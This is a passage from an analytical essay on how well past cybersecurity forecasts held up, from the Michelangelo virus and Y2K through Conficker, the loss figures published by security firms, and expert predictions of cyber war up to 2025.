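The rush to check computers was a second test of the forecast. If millions of PCs had carried Michelangelo, people should have found it everywhere in the two weeks before the date. They mostly found other viruses, and one called Stoned turned up about three times as often. Even at the peak, IBM logged at most about 0.4 incidents per 1,000 PCs in a fortnight across all viruses. An incident could involve several machines, but McAfee's 15% would have meant 150 infected PCs per 1,000. Home computers may have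 been less well protected than those in IBM's sample, but their infection rate was probably not hundreds of times higher. Mass destruction was therefore never likely, even if nobody had checked. The checks did have a smaller benefit, because IBM logged fewer incidents of all kinds for a few months afterwards.

The wire services dropped the subject by the morning of 7 March. An Associated Press reporter called the day "a dud" and noted that companies selling antivirus software had supplied many of the projections. McAfee said the press deserved a medal, and that the scare had hurt his business because people who hadn't paid for his software swamped it with calls. USA Today printed a different antivirus seller's list of other viruses due to strike that month.

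### The year 2000 bug

Memory was expensive in the early decades of computing, so programmers often stored years as two digits. Subtracting these years works until the year becomes 00. A program that calculates the age of someone born in 1960 gets 99 − 60 = 39 in 1999, but 00 − 60 = −60 in 2000. It might then refuse a pension, put records in the wrong order or simply stop. Some programmers might also have left out 29 February 2000, because they knew that century years usually aren't leap years but forgot the exception for those divisible by 400.

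The repair was simple in principle. Programmers had to find every two-digit year and put 19 or 20 in front of it, as The New York Review of Books explained before 2000. But date fields were buried in all sorts of programs, and nobody could tell how many of the some 50 billion microchips inside medical devices, factory controls and transport systems had the fault.

The fullest critical history is *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004). Quiggin, an Australian economist, had been one of the few public sceptics, so he had a side in the argument. At one extreme, he writes, people expected "The End Of The World As We Know It" and stored water and canned food. In the standard account, one failure would set off others and cause severe economic damage at the least. By late 1999 governments were saying that repairs had mostly solved the problem and that only minor disruption would follow. The sceptics, whom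 others called "Pollyannas", thought the danger had been small all along.

Some forecasts were more specific. Gartner, a consultancy that sold advice on repairs, expected 35% of failures to occur in 1999, 10% on 1 January 2000 and 55% over the rest of 2000. A British business group told travellers to avoid countries including Italy and Germany for five weeks around New Year.

Estimates of worldwide spending on repairs run as high as $500 billion. If that is right, the repairs cost more than all 24 events on Johansmeyer's list combined, even before adjusting for inflation. Australia supposedly spent A$12 billion, but Quiggin suspects this is too high because the federal government, which was more thorough than most, put the cost of its own programme at A$544 million.

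Very little failed on 1 January 2000. The worst fault reported from Australia or New Zealand was a wrong date stamp on a bus ticket machine, and a Slovenian magazine came out with the wrong date. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* also reports that an American spy satellite was out of action for a few days and that phone networks struggled because so many people called each other at midnight. Defenders of the repair programme then said that only 5% of the problems had emerged and listed sixteen more critical dates in 2000. Those dates passed quietly too, and governments soon closed programmes they had meant to run for years.

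The predictions of collapse and severe economic damage were wrong, and the official forecast of minor disruption was right. The sceptics were also right, though the word "may" made the headline on Quiggin's September 1999 column, "Y2k bug may never bite", as hard to refute as any warning.

### Did the repairs prevent a disaster?

By December 1999 officials and sceptics were predicting much the same New Year for opposite reasons, so the quiet New Year that followed couldn't settle who was right. What happened in places that had prepared little is more informative.

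Italy's official body for the year 2000 bug first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. Eastern Europe and most poorer countries did almost nothing. Russia and China spent little and had few problems. In the United States, surveys had shown that many of the 23 million small businesses weren't ready, yet few reported failures.

Writing on a blog as John Q (2009), in *An echo of Y2K*, Quiggin notes that many organisations began their 2000 financial year in April or July 1999, well before they had finished repairs. This was another test of the forecasts, and he found no reports of critical systems failing that year. Under Gartner's timetable, there should be about twice as many failures in 2000 as in 1999, so if there were none in 1999, there should be none in 2000 either. He concludes that by mid-1999 it was clear that most organisations could safely "fix on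 failure", meaning wait for something to break and then repair it.

An estimate of zero was too confident. If critical failures happened at random, seeing none in 1999 would still be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an expected number of three, and therefore with five or six in 2000, though that is still far from a catastrophe. A bigger weakness is that the start of a new financial year tests accounting software but is a poor test of machines that only read today's date. For those machines, Quiggin argues instead that equipment that loses the date whenever someone changes its battery can't depend on the date for anything vital.

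One reply from defenders of the repairs was that unprepared countries had borrowed American work. This has some merit, because a supplier that fixes a widely used program fixes it for every customer who installs the new version, including customers who have done nothing else. Quiggin answers that borrowing doesn't fit with the claim that every device needed its own check, and that if borrowing worked, Australia should have done it too. His first point is strong for custom-built software, which no outside supplier was going to fix. His second is weaker, because somebody had to do the work before others could copy it.

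Another reply was that countries such as Italy depended less on computers. Quiggin calls this absurd for a rich country, and adds that places with older machines and older code should have had more trouble. Italy is an imperfect test because it prepared its critical systems, although late. Its lack of serious trouble at New Year shows that it could skip much of the other work, but not what would have happened if its banks and power companies had done nothing.

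The American government also argued in its final report that many failures went unnoticed. In surveys before 2000, over 70% of companies said they had already had year 2000 glitches, and the public had heard about almost none of them. The fault was real and widespread, but these companies had fixed their glitches quickly and with little trouble, which is what Quiggin thought most organisations should plan to do.

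On balance, the evidence is strongly against the idea that spending $500 billion saved the world from collapse. It is much less clear for the few systems that couldn't be allowed to fail, because nearly every rich country repaired them. Quiggin accepts that the work prevented some fairly minor problems, and he exempts a few critical systems from his advice to wait. Governments made little effort to find out more. Australia's official review was 17 pages long and didn't compare costs with benefits. In *Y2K*, Quiggin looks back after 25 years and reports that hardly anyone has changed their mind.

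He attributes the overspending to managers' fear of blame. A manager who proposed waiting would gain little from being right and could be sued if something broke. Paying to repair everything was safe, because if nothing went wrong, the manager could credit the repairs. Spending was heaviest in English-speaking countries, where people could more easily sue, which fits this explanation. Forecasters had similar incentives, since few people would blame them for predicting a disaster that didn't happen.

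### How to test a self-defeating forecast

When a forecast is likely to change what people do, the forecaster should give one probability that assumes nobody responds and another that assumes people respond as expected. Suppose that in 1998 an alarmed forecaster gave each country a 60% chance of a serious breakdown without repairs and 2% with them, while a sceptic said 3% and 2%. The two would get identical scores for countries that made the repairs, whatever happened, because they disagree only about countries that didn't.

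Suppose ten countries make no repairs and none has a breakdown. If the countries are independent tests, the chance of this is about 1 in 10,000 (0.4¹⁰) for the alarmed forecaster, who expected about six breakdowns, and 74% (0.97¹⁰) for the sceptic. The result then favours the sceptic by a factor of about 7,000. But if the countries all run the same foreign software and its makers have already fixed it, they are closer to a single test, and the factor falls towards 2.4 (97% against 40%). Even 2.4 overstates the evidence for the sceptic if the makers' fixes kept those countries safe, because they would then no longer count as unrepaired. This is why borrowed repairs are the most important reply to Quiggin.

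When everybody responds to a warning, there is no unprepared group for comparison, so the best evidence is a measurement of the danger from before the response, like IBM's count of infected PCs. For the year 2000 bug, an organisation could also have set the clock forward on an unrepaired copy of its system and watched what broke. A list of the faults programmers fixed is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show how many of those faults would have stopped a payment or a power station.

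There is no comparable evidence for the Pearl Harbor warnings. The Pentagon reorganised its defences after Eligible Receiver, so the claim that warnings changed behaviour is partly true. But nobody had measured how many hostile states intended to attack, so nobody can say how many attacks the changes prevented.

People who warn to prompt action have a reason to leave out the second probability, since "this will probably be fine if you do the obvious things" doesn't win funding. According to Rivero's *Stop waiting for a "cyber Pearl Harbor"*, Panetta, who used the Pearl Harbor comparison in 2012, later described such language as "a club across the head" for people who won't pay attention. A condition also has to be specific enough for others to check, such as "unless banks finish testing their payment systems by June 1999". "Unless we act" is too vague, because some people will always have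 acted and others will always have done too little.

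## From 2001: cyberterrorism, internet worms and security firms' loss figures

The warnings of the 1990s were vague about who would attack, but after 11 September 2001 terrorists seemed the obvious candidates. Richard Clarke, the White House adviser on cybersecurity, argued that al-Qaida now talked less about killing people and more about damaging Western economies, and that it could use computers to do so.

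In June 2002 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, released a survey of 395 IT professionals, most of whom expected a major cyberattack on the American government within 12 months. The alliance wanted agencies to spend more on security, and faster. *IT Pros Predict Major Cyber-Attack* (Carlson, 2002) points out that the survey didn't ask respondents why they expected an attack, so their answers could reflect inside knowledge, fear or self-interest. The forecast had a deadline but no definition of "major", so it cannot be scored.

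### Would terrorists bother?

In *Is Cyber Terror Next?*, a November 2001 essay for the Social Science Research Council, Georgetown University computer scientist Dorothy Denning accepted that power grids and other vital systems were vulnerable, but questioned whether anyone had both the skill and the wish to attack them. Many hackers had the skill but few wanted to hurt anyone, while terrorists seemed to lack the skill. Terrorists also had reasons to prefer bombs. Computer systems are complicated, so an attacker can't easily control how much damage follows, and an attack that injures nobody is less dramatic.

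Her best evidence came from two studies at the Naval Postgraduate School in California. The first, in 1999, concluded that terrorist groups generally lacked the people and resources for anything beyond annoying hacks. For the second, in 2000, researchers brought together academics, a hacker and five people with experience in armed groups such as the PLO, the Tamil Tigers and Colombia's FARC. The participants acted out a conflict based on Chechnya. They authorised a single cyberattack, on the Russian stock exchange, because they thought most Russians wouldn't mind. They rejected mass disruption of online commerce as too indiscriminate.

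The researchers admitted that their sample was small. It may also have covered the wrong groups, because the 1999 study had picked out religious groups as the only type likely to want the most damaging methods, and the armed groups Denning lists for the second study were mostly nationalist or revolutionary.

Denning didn't rule out cyberterrorism. She noted that Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that gassed the Tokyo subway in 1995, had developed software for at least 80 Japanese firms and ten government agencies, often as a subcontractor without the customer's knowledge. She also expected the next generation of terrorists to have better tools and more skill. She concluded that truck bombs and hijacked vehicles were the greater threat "at least for now", but she gave no date, so the forecast cannot be scored.

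OODA Loop (2003) reports that James Lewis, the think-tank expert who later separated the two meanings of "cyber Pearl Harbor", had counted more than 1,800 physical terrorist attacks since 1995 and no major cyberterrorism. If the mix of attacks stayed the same, this base rate would put the share of major cyberattacks below about one in 600, at the 95% confidence level. Denning's point about the next generation is a reason to doubt that it would stay the same.

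### The Digital Pearl Harbor exercise

In July 2002 the US Naval War College and Gartner, the consultancy that had forecast when year 2000 failures would occur, ran a three-day exercise called Digital Pearl Harbor to explore what a skilled, well-funded attacker could achieve. About 100 experts took part, 20 of them as attackers, according to the Computer Crime Research Center. In the scenario, the attackers had $200 million, five years to prepare and the kind of intelligence a state could provide. They attacked no real systems, but they planned with real techniques that a panel of experts had checked. The Register's *Mock cyberwar fails to end mock civilization* (2002) describes the plans target by target.

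| Target | What the attackers thought possible | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Telephones | A brief collapse of network capacity | Perhaps 200 people and a lot of money |
| Electricity | Cascading failures in one large metropolitan area | Physical attacks on power lines, recruited insiders and timing to within hours |
| Payments | Masses of small fake transactions hidden among wages and benefits | A holiday weekend, and 30 to 45 days before the public noticed |
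| Internet | Failures lasting a few days | $50 million, six months and four teams |

Craig Koerner, who taught war gaming at the college, said that lasting damage to the whole country was virtually impossible, but called the scenario "too plausible for comfort". Reporters could therefore write opposite stories. The Register mocked the exercise, while Route Fifty's *War college calls a digital Pearl Harbor doable* (2002) led with the organisers' view that an attack was feasible. Route Fifty's follow-up column, *A digital Pearl Harbor might not be so easy* (2002), stressed that an attack would be neither cheap nor easy.

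The exercise was a scenario, so it cannot be scored. It was more useful than Eligible Receiver in one way, because the organisers published the budget and preparation time they had assumed, so outsiders could judge whether any terrorist group had them. Even with that budget and time, the attackers had no plan for a level A event (thousands of deaths or the breakdown of a nation's essential services). The head of the telephone team also said that a bomb down a Manhattan manhole would be far easier and cheaper, which was much the same as Denning's argument.

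Koerner came closer to a forecast when he called the American economy "an almost irresistible target". He gave no deadline, but no known group has since carried out a coordinated attack of this kind on the United States.

### IDC's forecast for 2003

IDC, a market research firm, made a much stronger forecast. On 12 December 2002 its chief research officer, John Gantz, predicted that a major cyberterrorism event in 2003 would harm the economy and cripple the internet for at least a day or two. It might be a flood of traffic, a break-in or even a physical attack on key parts of the network. Frauenheim (2002), in *IDC*, a report for CNET, presents this as an unconditional forecast, one of ten that the firm produced by polling its 700 or so analysts. Batista (2002), in *IDC*, a Wired News article, describes the event as retaliation that would follow if the United States went to war with Iraq.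 The war began in March 2003, so the forecast applied under either account.

IDC's main evidence was an attack in October 2002 on the 13 root servers, the computers that hold the internet's master directory. Investigators considered it the largest attack on the internet up to then, yet most users noticed nothing. IDC called it a blueprint for worse attacks, though a sceptic could equally have cited it as evidence that the defences worked.

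Six weeks after the forecast, on 25 January 2003, a worm called Slammer spread around the world. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, according to CAIDA (2003), an internet measurement group. Airlines cancelled flights and cash machines failed. An emergency centre outside Seattle that served at least 14 fire departments worked with pencil and paper for hours, CBS News reported.

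IDC's forecast was wrong. Slammer doesn't fulfil it, because IDC had forecast terrorism, which Denning (2000) defined in *Cyberterrorism*, her testimony to Congress, as an attack meant to intimidate or coerce a government or its people for political or social ends. Nobody has tied Slammer to any such aim, and it came two months before the war that was supposed to provoke the attack.

IDC was right to expect trouble in 2003, the costliest year on Johansmeyer's list of large cyber events, but wrong about the source. A client who prepared for attacks by Iraqi sympathisers would have gained little, while one who installed a patch that Microsoft had released months earlier would have been safe from Slammer.

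Gantz said IDC usually got seven of its ten predictions right. If we read that as a 70% chance of cyberterrorism, the Brier score is 0.49, about twice as bad as the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. That reading is a little harsh, because the list also included much safer predictions, such as more spam.

Reassuring forecasts could be just as hard to judge. *Security 2004* (Fisher, 2003) reports that in November 2003 Vincent Weafer of Symantec, an antivirus firm, did not expect a massive, crippling event the following year. The MyDoom worm arrived in January 2004. Weafer was badly wrong if it really cost $38 billion, but he may have been right if that figure is as inflated as critics suspect.

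### Conficker and 1 April 2009

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008, when many people thought large worms had died out. Microsoft had patched the flaw it used about four weeks earlier. Conficker linked infected computers into a botnet, a network that its controller can command remotely. Each day, all the machines generated the same new list of 250 web addresses and checked them for instructions, so the worm's author needed to register only one. Researchers worked out how the worm generated the list, and a volunteer coalition of companies and academics, the Conficker Working Group, began to register or block the addresses first.

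The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history paid for by the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that in early 2009 the worm's author released a version that, from 1 April, would draw from 50,000 addresses a day. Phillip Porras of the research institute SRI told The New York Times that in the worst case Conficker could become a weapon able to disrupt "the Internet itself", and the television programme 60 Minutes covered the threat. On 31 March publicists inundated technology writers with emails. The Los Angeles Times' *April 1 damage from Conficker worm not likely to catch up* (2009) quotes one that offered an interview with a firm selling antivirus software.

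Several people who had studied the worm expected little to happen on 1 April. Joe Stewart of the security firm SecureWorks correctly predicted "no April 1st outbreak". F-Secure, which sold antivirus software, also told the public that nothing major was likely. *The Conficker Mystery* (Hypponen, 2009) reprints its reasons. Machines with the new version could pass updates directly to one another, so the worm's author had no need to wait for 1 April and no reason to prefer it to 5 April. F-Secure also listed five earlier viruses and worms with trigger dates, beginning with Michelangelo, that had attracted the same kind of coverage.

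On 1 April, infected machines switched to the new list and did nothing else of note. Microsoft told customers in *April 1 2009 and Conficker* (2009) that the same machines would try again on 2 April, 10 April and beyond. About a week later, the worm's author sent some of the machines a spam-sending program and a fake antivirus product designed to trick owners into paying.

It is unclear whether the working group prevented a disaster. Its members told the Rendon Group that it had kept the worm's author from controlling the botnet, but they were judging their own work. The author's conduct offers some independent evidence. The April update proved that the author could reach the machines with the new version, up to a million or so, without the blocked addresses, and the author used that access for a petty scam. The blocking probably mattered more for the several million machines with older versions,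 most of which had no such back route. Even there, the Rendon Group remarks, the author didn't seem to have tried very hard.

Afterwards each side blamed the other for the hype. In WeLiveSecurity's *So, nothing happened?* (2009), a writer for the antivirus firm ESET predicted that the outsiders who had exaggerated the threat would now dismiss it as sellers' hype, and wondered whether responding to the panic had made it worse. The security expert Bruce Schneier told CBS News that a threat needs "a name and a date to make the news". Without a date, Conficker dropped out of the news, but *Post-mortem of a Zombie* found nearly a million machines still infected six years after researchers had cut off the botnet.

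Johansmeyer puts Conficker's cost at $9.1 billion because all four sources he found agree on it. A year after the outbreak, between 5 and 13 million computers were infected with the older versions. Dividing the cost by those numbers gives $700 to $1,800 per machine, which seems high for a worm that did little visible damage and could be removed with Microsoft's security tool. Some large organisations, including the French and German militaries, did have expensive clean-ups, and many other machines had been infected and cleaned before that count. But the four sources may agree only because they copied one another, as seems to have happened with MyDoom.

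### How security firms produced their totals

The British firm mi2g produced the estimates behind more than half of Johansmeyer's total but never disclosed how it made them. Johansmeyer thinks the context suggests that it had some method. He even calls other experts' criticism of mi2g perhaps the greatest sign of its credibility. That is a strange argument, since an accusation of exaggeration isn't evidence of accuracy. A better point in mi2g's favour is that it sometimes played events down.

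Nobody collected the victims' costs, so no data could confirm mi2g's figures. For Melissa, a 1999 email worm, the FBI put the damage at $80 million, while other published estimates ran from $1.1 billion to $1.5 billion. Johansmeyer discarded the FBI's figure as an outlier. It may well have missed many victims, but it was the only estimate from a law enforcement agency.

The antivirus company McAfee announced a much bigger number in January 2009, saying that data theft and security breaches had cost businesses more than $1 trillion in 2008. It had commissioned a survey for its report *Unsecured Economies*, in which over 800 technology executives estimated that their companies had lost a combined $4.6 billion in intellectual property and spent about $600 million on repairs. McAfee extrapolated from the survey to companies worldwide to reach $1 trillion, about 190 times the sum of those two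 figures. The number appeared in the press release but not in the report. In ProPublica's *Does Cybercrime Really Cost $1 Trillion?*, Maass and Rajagopalan (2012) found that researchers who had worked on the report doubted the number. By then President Obama had repeated it in a speech.

Nobody could check the $1 trillion figure against outcomes either, since companies rarely know what a stolen design is worth to a rival. In 2013 McAfee sponsored a new estimate by Lewis and a colleague. Their range was $300 billion to $1 trillion, so its upper end was the earlier estimate's minimum.

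Cybersecurity Ventures, a research and publishing firm, gave even higher figures. In 2016 it forecast that cybercrime would cost the world $6 trillion a year by 2021, double its $3 trillion figure for 2015. In 2020 it forecast $10.5 trillion for 2025. The second forecast equals the first plus growth of 15% a year for four years (6 × 1.15⁴ = 10.5), so any error in the first also affects the second. The total includes stolen money, lost productivity, stolen intellectual property and harm to reputations. Nobody measures most of these worldwide, so neither forecast can be scored, even though both give a number and a date.

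The loss figures look implausible. A loss of $10.5 trillion would be about 9% of the world's annual output and 33 times the $318 billion that Johansmeyer gives for losses from natural disasters in 2024.

For comparison, victims reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI's complaint centre for 2024. The United States accounts for roughly a quarter of the world economy, so a crude global equivalent is $66 billion. For the $10.5 trillion figure to be right, victims would have to report only about 0.6% of what they lose.

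Reported losses understate the real total, because many victims never report and those who do often leave costs out. Ransomware losses reported to the FBI for 2024 were only about $12 million, which excludes lost business, staff time and replacement equipment. That year's attack on Change Healthcare alone cost $1.6 billion. Most of the FBI's $16.6 billion total came from fraud, such as fake investments, which doesn't require compromising a computer system. The total is therefore a poor guide to the cost of attacks on systems, but it's still hard to see how the missing losses could be 160 times the reported ones.

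### How a few answers can dominate a survey

Many loss totals start from surveys. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley explained how these surveys can go wrong. One person can report a loss thousands of times larger than anyone else's, so a single false answer can distort the total far more than it could in an election poll, where each person counts as one vote. Mistakes don't cancel out either, because people can overstate a loss by any amount but can't report one below zero.

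Suppose a firm surveys 1,000 people to estimate losses among 200 million adults, so each answer represents 200,000 people. Nine respondents say they lost $500 each, one says $50,000 and the other 990 say they lost nothing. Their losses total $54,500, which scales up to $10.9 billion. One person's unchecked answer accounts for $10 billion of that. If that person typed an extra zero and really lost $5,000, the estimate falls to $1.9 billion.

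The problem remains even if everyone answers honestly. Suppose that one adult in 10,000 loses $50,000, and that small losses are as common as in the survey. True losses are then $1.9 billion. About nine surveys in ten will include nobody with a big loss and report $0.9 billion, less than half the true figure. Most of the rest will include one such person and report $10.9 billion, nearly six times the true figure. If ten firms run the survey, the highest estimate is the most likely to make the news.

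Florêncio and Herley found that one or two survey answers often accounted for most of a published estimate. In the US Federal Trade Commission's 2006 identity theft survey, two answers would have added $37 billion to the total. The commission excluded them and reported about $16 billion.

An alternative is to estimate each crime separately from whatever records exist. Ross Anderson, Chris Barton, Rainer Böhme and colleagues (2012) did this in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, at the request of Britain's Ministry of Defence. The government had published an estimate by the security contractor Detica that cybercrime cost the country £27 billion a year, which many experts disbelieved. Anderson and colleagues refused to give a total of their own because the categories were too different to add up. Tax and welfare fraud, which criminals now commit online, cost a typical citizen a few hundred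 pounds a year. Card fraud and similar crimes cost tens of pounds. Crimes that exist only because of computers took tens of pence, but defending against them cost at least ten times as much. For example, a botnet that sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners around $2.7 million, while the world spent more than $1 billion on spam filters and other defences.

The group repeated the exercise in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) and found much the same overall pattern, although phones had replaced PCs for many people and about half of all property crime had moved online. Payment fraud had more than doubled in value but fallen slightly as a share of payments. If cybercrime as a whole had doubled every six years, as Cybersecurity Ventures supposed, the cost per citizen should have risen noticeably. However, the group's records were patchy, and it too struggled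 to value stolen secrets.

### Interest, bias and self-graded predictions

Firms that sell protection gain from high loss figures, and so do officials who want a budget and journalists who want readers. Victims often have the opposite interest, since a company that admits a loss may scare its customers. These incentives don't show that a given figure is wrong, and showing bias would require repeated errors in the direction that benefits the source.

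Security firms have sometimes exaggerated. In 1992, McAfee's founder made a forecast for the Michelangelo virus that was far too high, and the company's trillion-dollar loss figure went well beyond its own survey. The published damage estimates for the Melissa virus were all far above the FBI's. But critics remembered these cases because they were bad, so we can't use them to tell how often sellers exaggerate.

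Some firms publish predictions each year and then grade themselves. IDC gave itself 7.5 out of 10 for 2002, while rival analysts, who had their own reasons to be harsh, put it at about half, according to Batista (2002), in *Tech Forecasts*. The research firm Forrester graded its predictions for 2016, and did so again in *Reflections On 2020*. At Bugcrowd, a company that organises hackers to find flaws for its customers, one author marked his own predictions for 2025. *From Projection to Proof*, from the security firm Cyble, calls every one of the firm's 2024 predictions "strikingly accurate".

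| Firm and year | Prediction | Own grade | Stricter verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC, 2002 | Companies will reset their security plans | Correct | Probably a miss, since companies cut their IT budgets |
| Forrester, 2016 | Two chief executives will step down over a breach | B | Miss. It cited a party chair and Iceland's prime minister |
| Forrester, 2020 | A local government will seek disaster relief for ransomware | A | Not shown. It cited state budgets and training |
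| Forrester, 2020 | Deepfakes will cost businesses over $250 million | D | Cannot be scored, because nobody measured the losses |
| Bugcrowd, 2025 | In ten years, people will probably see this as a defining period | Validated | Cannot be scored for another decade |
| Cyble, 2024 | Attackers will keep using old, unpatched flaws | Accurate | Hit, but a very easy one |

Each of these grades is at least as generous as the stricter verdict. Forrester's scale made generous grading easier because it had a D for predictions that were "too early" as well as an F for things that didn't happen, and a failed forecast for a single year can nearly always be called early. Still, Forrester deserves some credit for publishing specific predictions and a scale, which let readers disagree with its marks. The grades are good evidence that firms overrate their own forecasts, but weaker evidence that they exaggerate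 danger. Forrester's forecast of a 6% rise in healthcare security budgets, for example, was too low (the rise was 8%).

Sellers can also reply, often correctly, that they hold the best data. IBM sold antivirus software, and its incident logs were the best evidence that Michelangelo was rare. F-Secure could predict that little would happen on 1 April because its staff had analysed Conficker's code, while people who had never seen the code were predicting chaos. In both cases, ignoring sellers would have meant ignoring the most accurate forecasters.

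Security firms' figures are more reliable when other groups can check them. F-Secure estimated that Conficker infected 15 million machines at its peak. Others thought this was too high, but nearly everyone agreed that the number was above five million, because several groups ran servers that the infected machines contacted and could compare their counts. Rival firms have no similar data to compare when they estimate the cost of a stolen design or a damaged reputation.

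## 2012 to 2025: expert forecasts whose dates have passed

In 2010 Richard Clarke and Robert Knake published *Cyber War*, a book that imagines a huge cyberattack on the United States. Clarke, a former White House adviser who had warned that al-Qaida might attack through computers, was by then running a security consultancy. *The Attack Coming From Bytes, Not Bombs* (Kakutani, 2010), a review in The New York Times, summarises the scenario. The power fails in New York, Los Angeles, Washington and more than 100 other cities, subways crash, trains derail and aircraft fall from the sky. Pipelines explode, chemical plants release chlorine, and banks lose all their data. Clarke thought all this could happen in 15 minutes, according to the copy of the review on LISNews.

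In a radio interview, Michigan Public's *Richard Clarke on the Growing Cyberwar Threat* (2010), Clarke said that the new Cyber Command would protect the military, and that the Department of Homeland Security might one day be able to protect civilian agencies. He said the government's answer for pipelines, railways and banks was "pretty much, 'You're on your own'". He didn't believe private companies could hold off a sophisticated attacker by themselves. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Book Review*, praised much of the discussion in Clarke's book but complained of fear-mongering, mostly near the beginning.

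Panetta made a similar case in his 2012 speech, arguing that attacks were escalating. In the transcript, Lawfare's *SecDef Panetta Speech on Cybersecurity*, he cited the data-wiping Shamoon virus, an attack on a Qatari gas company days later, the break-ins at American plants, and attacks that had just disrupted the websites of large American banks. He then warned of derailed trains and poisoned water, and called the present "a pre-9/11 moment". A Brookings op-ed, *Pentagon Chief Reveals ‘Classified’ Cyber Threats … That You Read in August*, dismissed the speech as "heated rhetoric" and pointed out that the newly declassified material had been public for two months.

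Panetta also gave a reason to doubt his own scenario. He said the Pentagon had become much better at tracing attacks, so aggressors should expect it to find them and hold them accountable. A government that believed him would have a strong reason not to derail American trains in peacetime.

### Rid and Lawson's objections

Thomas Rid, a scholar of war studies, rejected the idea of cyber war in a 2012 article and then in a book, both called *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*. By his definition, an act of war must be at least potentially violent, be a means to an end, and serve a wider political purpose. He reviewed the publicly known cases and found that most lacked violence. He wrote that no attack by computer code had ever killed or hurt anyone.

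Rid explained why in a follow-up, *More Attacks Less Violence* (2013). Code can injure someone only through a machine that a computer controls, so an attacker who wants to kill has to find a suitable machine and turn it into a weapon. That takes more than getting into a control system, which is all Panetta's evidence showed attackers had done.

Stone (2013), in *Cyber War Will Take Place!*, replied that Rid needed to separate force, violence and lethality more carefully, and argued that an attack that wrecks things without killing anyone can still be an act of war. Whether Rid's title holds up as a prediction therefore depends on the definition of war. A destructive worm such as NotPetya might refute it under Stone's definition, but Rid's definition requires an attack at least capable of violence against people.

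In *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, Sean Lawson, who later studied the phrase "cyber Pearl Harbor" with Middleton, argued that stories in which society collapses after a cyberattack on infrastructure are unrealistic. He cited military history and the sociology of disasters, which suggest that societies cope with destruction better than planners expect. He also worried that such stories push governments towards central, military control of networks, when they would do better to make many separate systems easier to repair.

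Lawson noticed that the expected attacker kept changing. Forecasters expected foreign spies in the 1980s, terrorists in the 1990s, hostile states when George W. Bush took office, terrorists again after 11 September 2001, and then Saddam Hussein's Iraq. This suggests that they picked the attacker from the news and left the rest of the forecast unchanged, much as IDC did in its forecast for 2003.

None of these four men gave a date, so their claims cannot be scored, but they implied different things about the years up to 2025. If Clarke and Panetta were right about both what attackers could do and what attackers wanted to do, some smaller versions of their scenarios should have happened by then, such as a deadly derailment or a poisoned city reservoir. Rid's argument implied plenty of spying and sabotage with very little direct violence. Lawson's implied that infrastructure would sometimes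 fail and people would cope.

Events turned out much closer to what Rid and Lawson expected. No level A event (thousands of deaths or the breakdown of a nation's essential services) is known to have occurred. Still, Clarke was right about where the defences were weak. NotPetya and the ransomware that followed did much of their damage at private companies. Panetta was also right to expect more attacks like Shamoon, since NotPetya destroyed data too, on a much larger scale.

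Both sides can cite the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline. Friedemann, who reviewed Clarke's book on her blog, presents it as a sign of worse to come. Clarke's list included pipelines, and a criminal gang's ransomware forced the shutdown of one that carried half the petrol, diesel and jet fuel going from the Gulf Coast to the north-eastern United States. Thousands of filling stations ran out of fuel. But the pipeline didn't explode and, as Lawson would have expected, the shortage ended within weeks without anything like a social collapse.

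Rid's explanation of why cyberattacks rarely hurt people has held up less well. Evidence on American hospitals suggests that ransomware killed some patients from 2016 onwards. The attackers wanted money, so this wasn't war by Rid's definition. But they didn't need to turn any machine into a weapon, because cutting off the records and systems that staff relied on was dangerous enough.

### The Pew and Elon canvass

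The Pew Research Center and Elon University asked a version of the same question with a deadline. They asked whether, by 2025, a major cyber attack would have done "widespread harm" to a country's security and its ability to protect itself and its population (Pew Research Center, *Cyber Attacks Likely to Increase*, 2014). They defined "widespread harm" as "significant loss of life", or losses, damage or theft "at the levels of tens of billions of dollars". Of the 1,642 people who answered, 61% said yes and 39% said no.

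The respondents weren't a random sample, and many weren't security experts. The organisers invited more than 12,000 people between November 2013 and January 2014 (Pew Research Center, 2014). Some were experts from earlier rounds, and others came from academic mailing lists or Pew's own list of people who follow technology. Fewer than 14% answered this question. Across the whole canvass, 84% of respondents were based in North America. When asked for their main area of interest, 19% said research scientist, 8% said technology developer or administrator, and 33% chose "other". Pew warned that the results describe only the people who took part.

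The reasons people gave are more informative than the percentages. Elon University's *Networking everything magnifies vulnerabilities and dangers* prints many of them. Among those who answered yes, the lawyer Stewart Baker argued that attacking a power grid is cheap for a weak country, easy to deny and getting easier every year. He thought Iran, Syria and North Korea were already a worry and that the militant group Hezbollah would be next. Henning Schulzrinne, a Columbia University professor, pointed to banks and power companies that ran old systems and were reluctant to pay for new ones. Christian Huitema of Microsoft wrote that, historically, countries have usually used a new weapon once or twice before realising it is too dangerous and turning to diplomacy.

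The best arguments for no were about motive and scale. David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, said that states able to mount such an attack didn't want to, and that terrorists who might want to lacked the skill and had easier ways to do the same damage. Denning had made the same argument in 2001. Clark added that the odds were low but not zero. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, compared the threshold with the cost of hurricanes. Most had cost around $20 billion and Katrina about $100 billion, and he thought a cyberattack would have to keep systems down for several days to get near that.

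Another argument for no was that small attacks make large ones harder. Seth Finkelstein, a programmer, said constant low-level crime forces companies to fix weaknesses that a more dangerous attacker could have used, much as an infection trains the immune system. Bob Briscoe of British Telecom suggested a different reason, that anyone good enough to cause great harm would prefer to stay hidden and keep stealing.

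NotPetya partly contradicts Clark's argument. Russia had both the skill and a motive, because it was in conflict with Ukraine. A state could therefore set out to do serious damage to one country and end up hurting companies in dozens of others, which Clark's argument doesn't allow for. Varian's forecast held up better, because at $10 billion NotPetya cost about half as much as one of the ordinary hurricanes in his comparison. RAND's highest estimate, $57 billion, would put it well above them, though.

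Joel Halpern, an engineer at Ericsson, said a loss of tens of billions of dollars wouldn't surprise him, but he thought an accident was the more likely cause. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 was that sort of accident, so he was right to take accidents seriously, though it cost too little to meet Pew's threshold.

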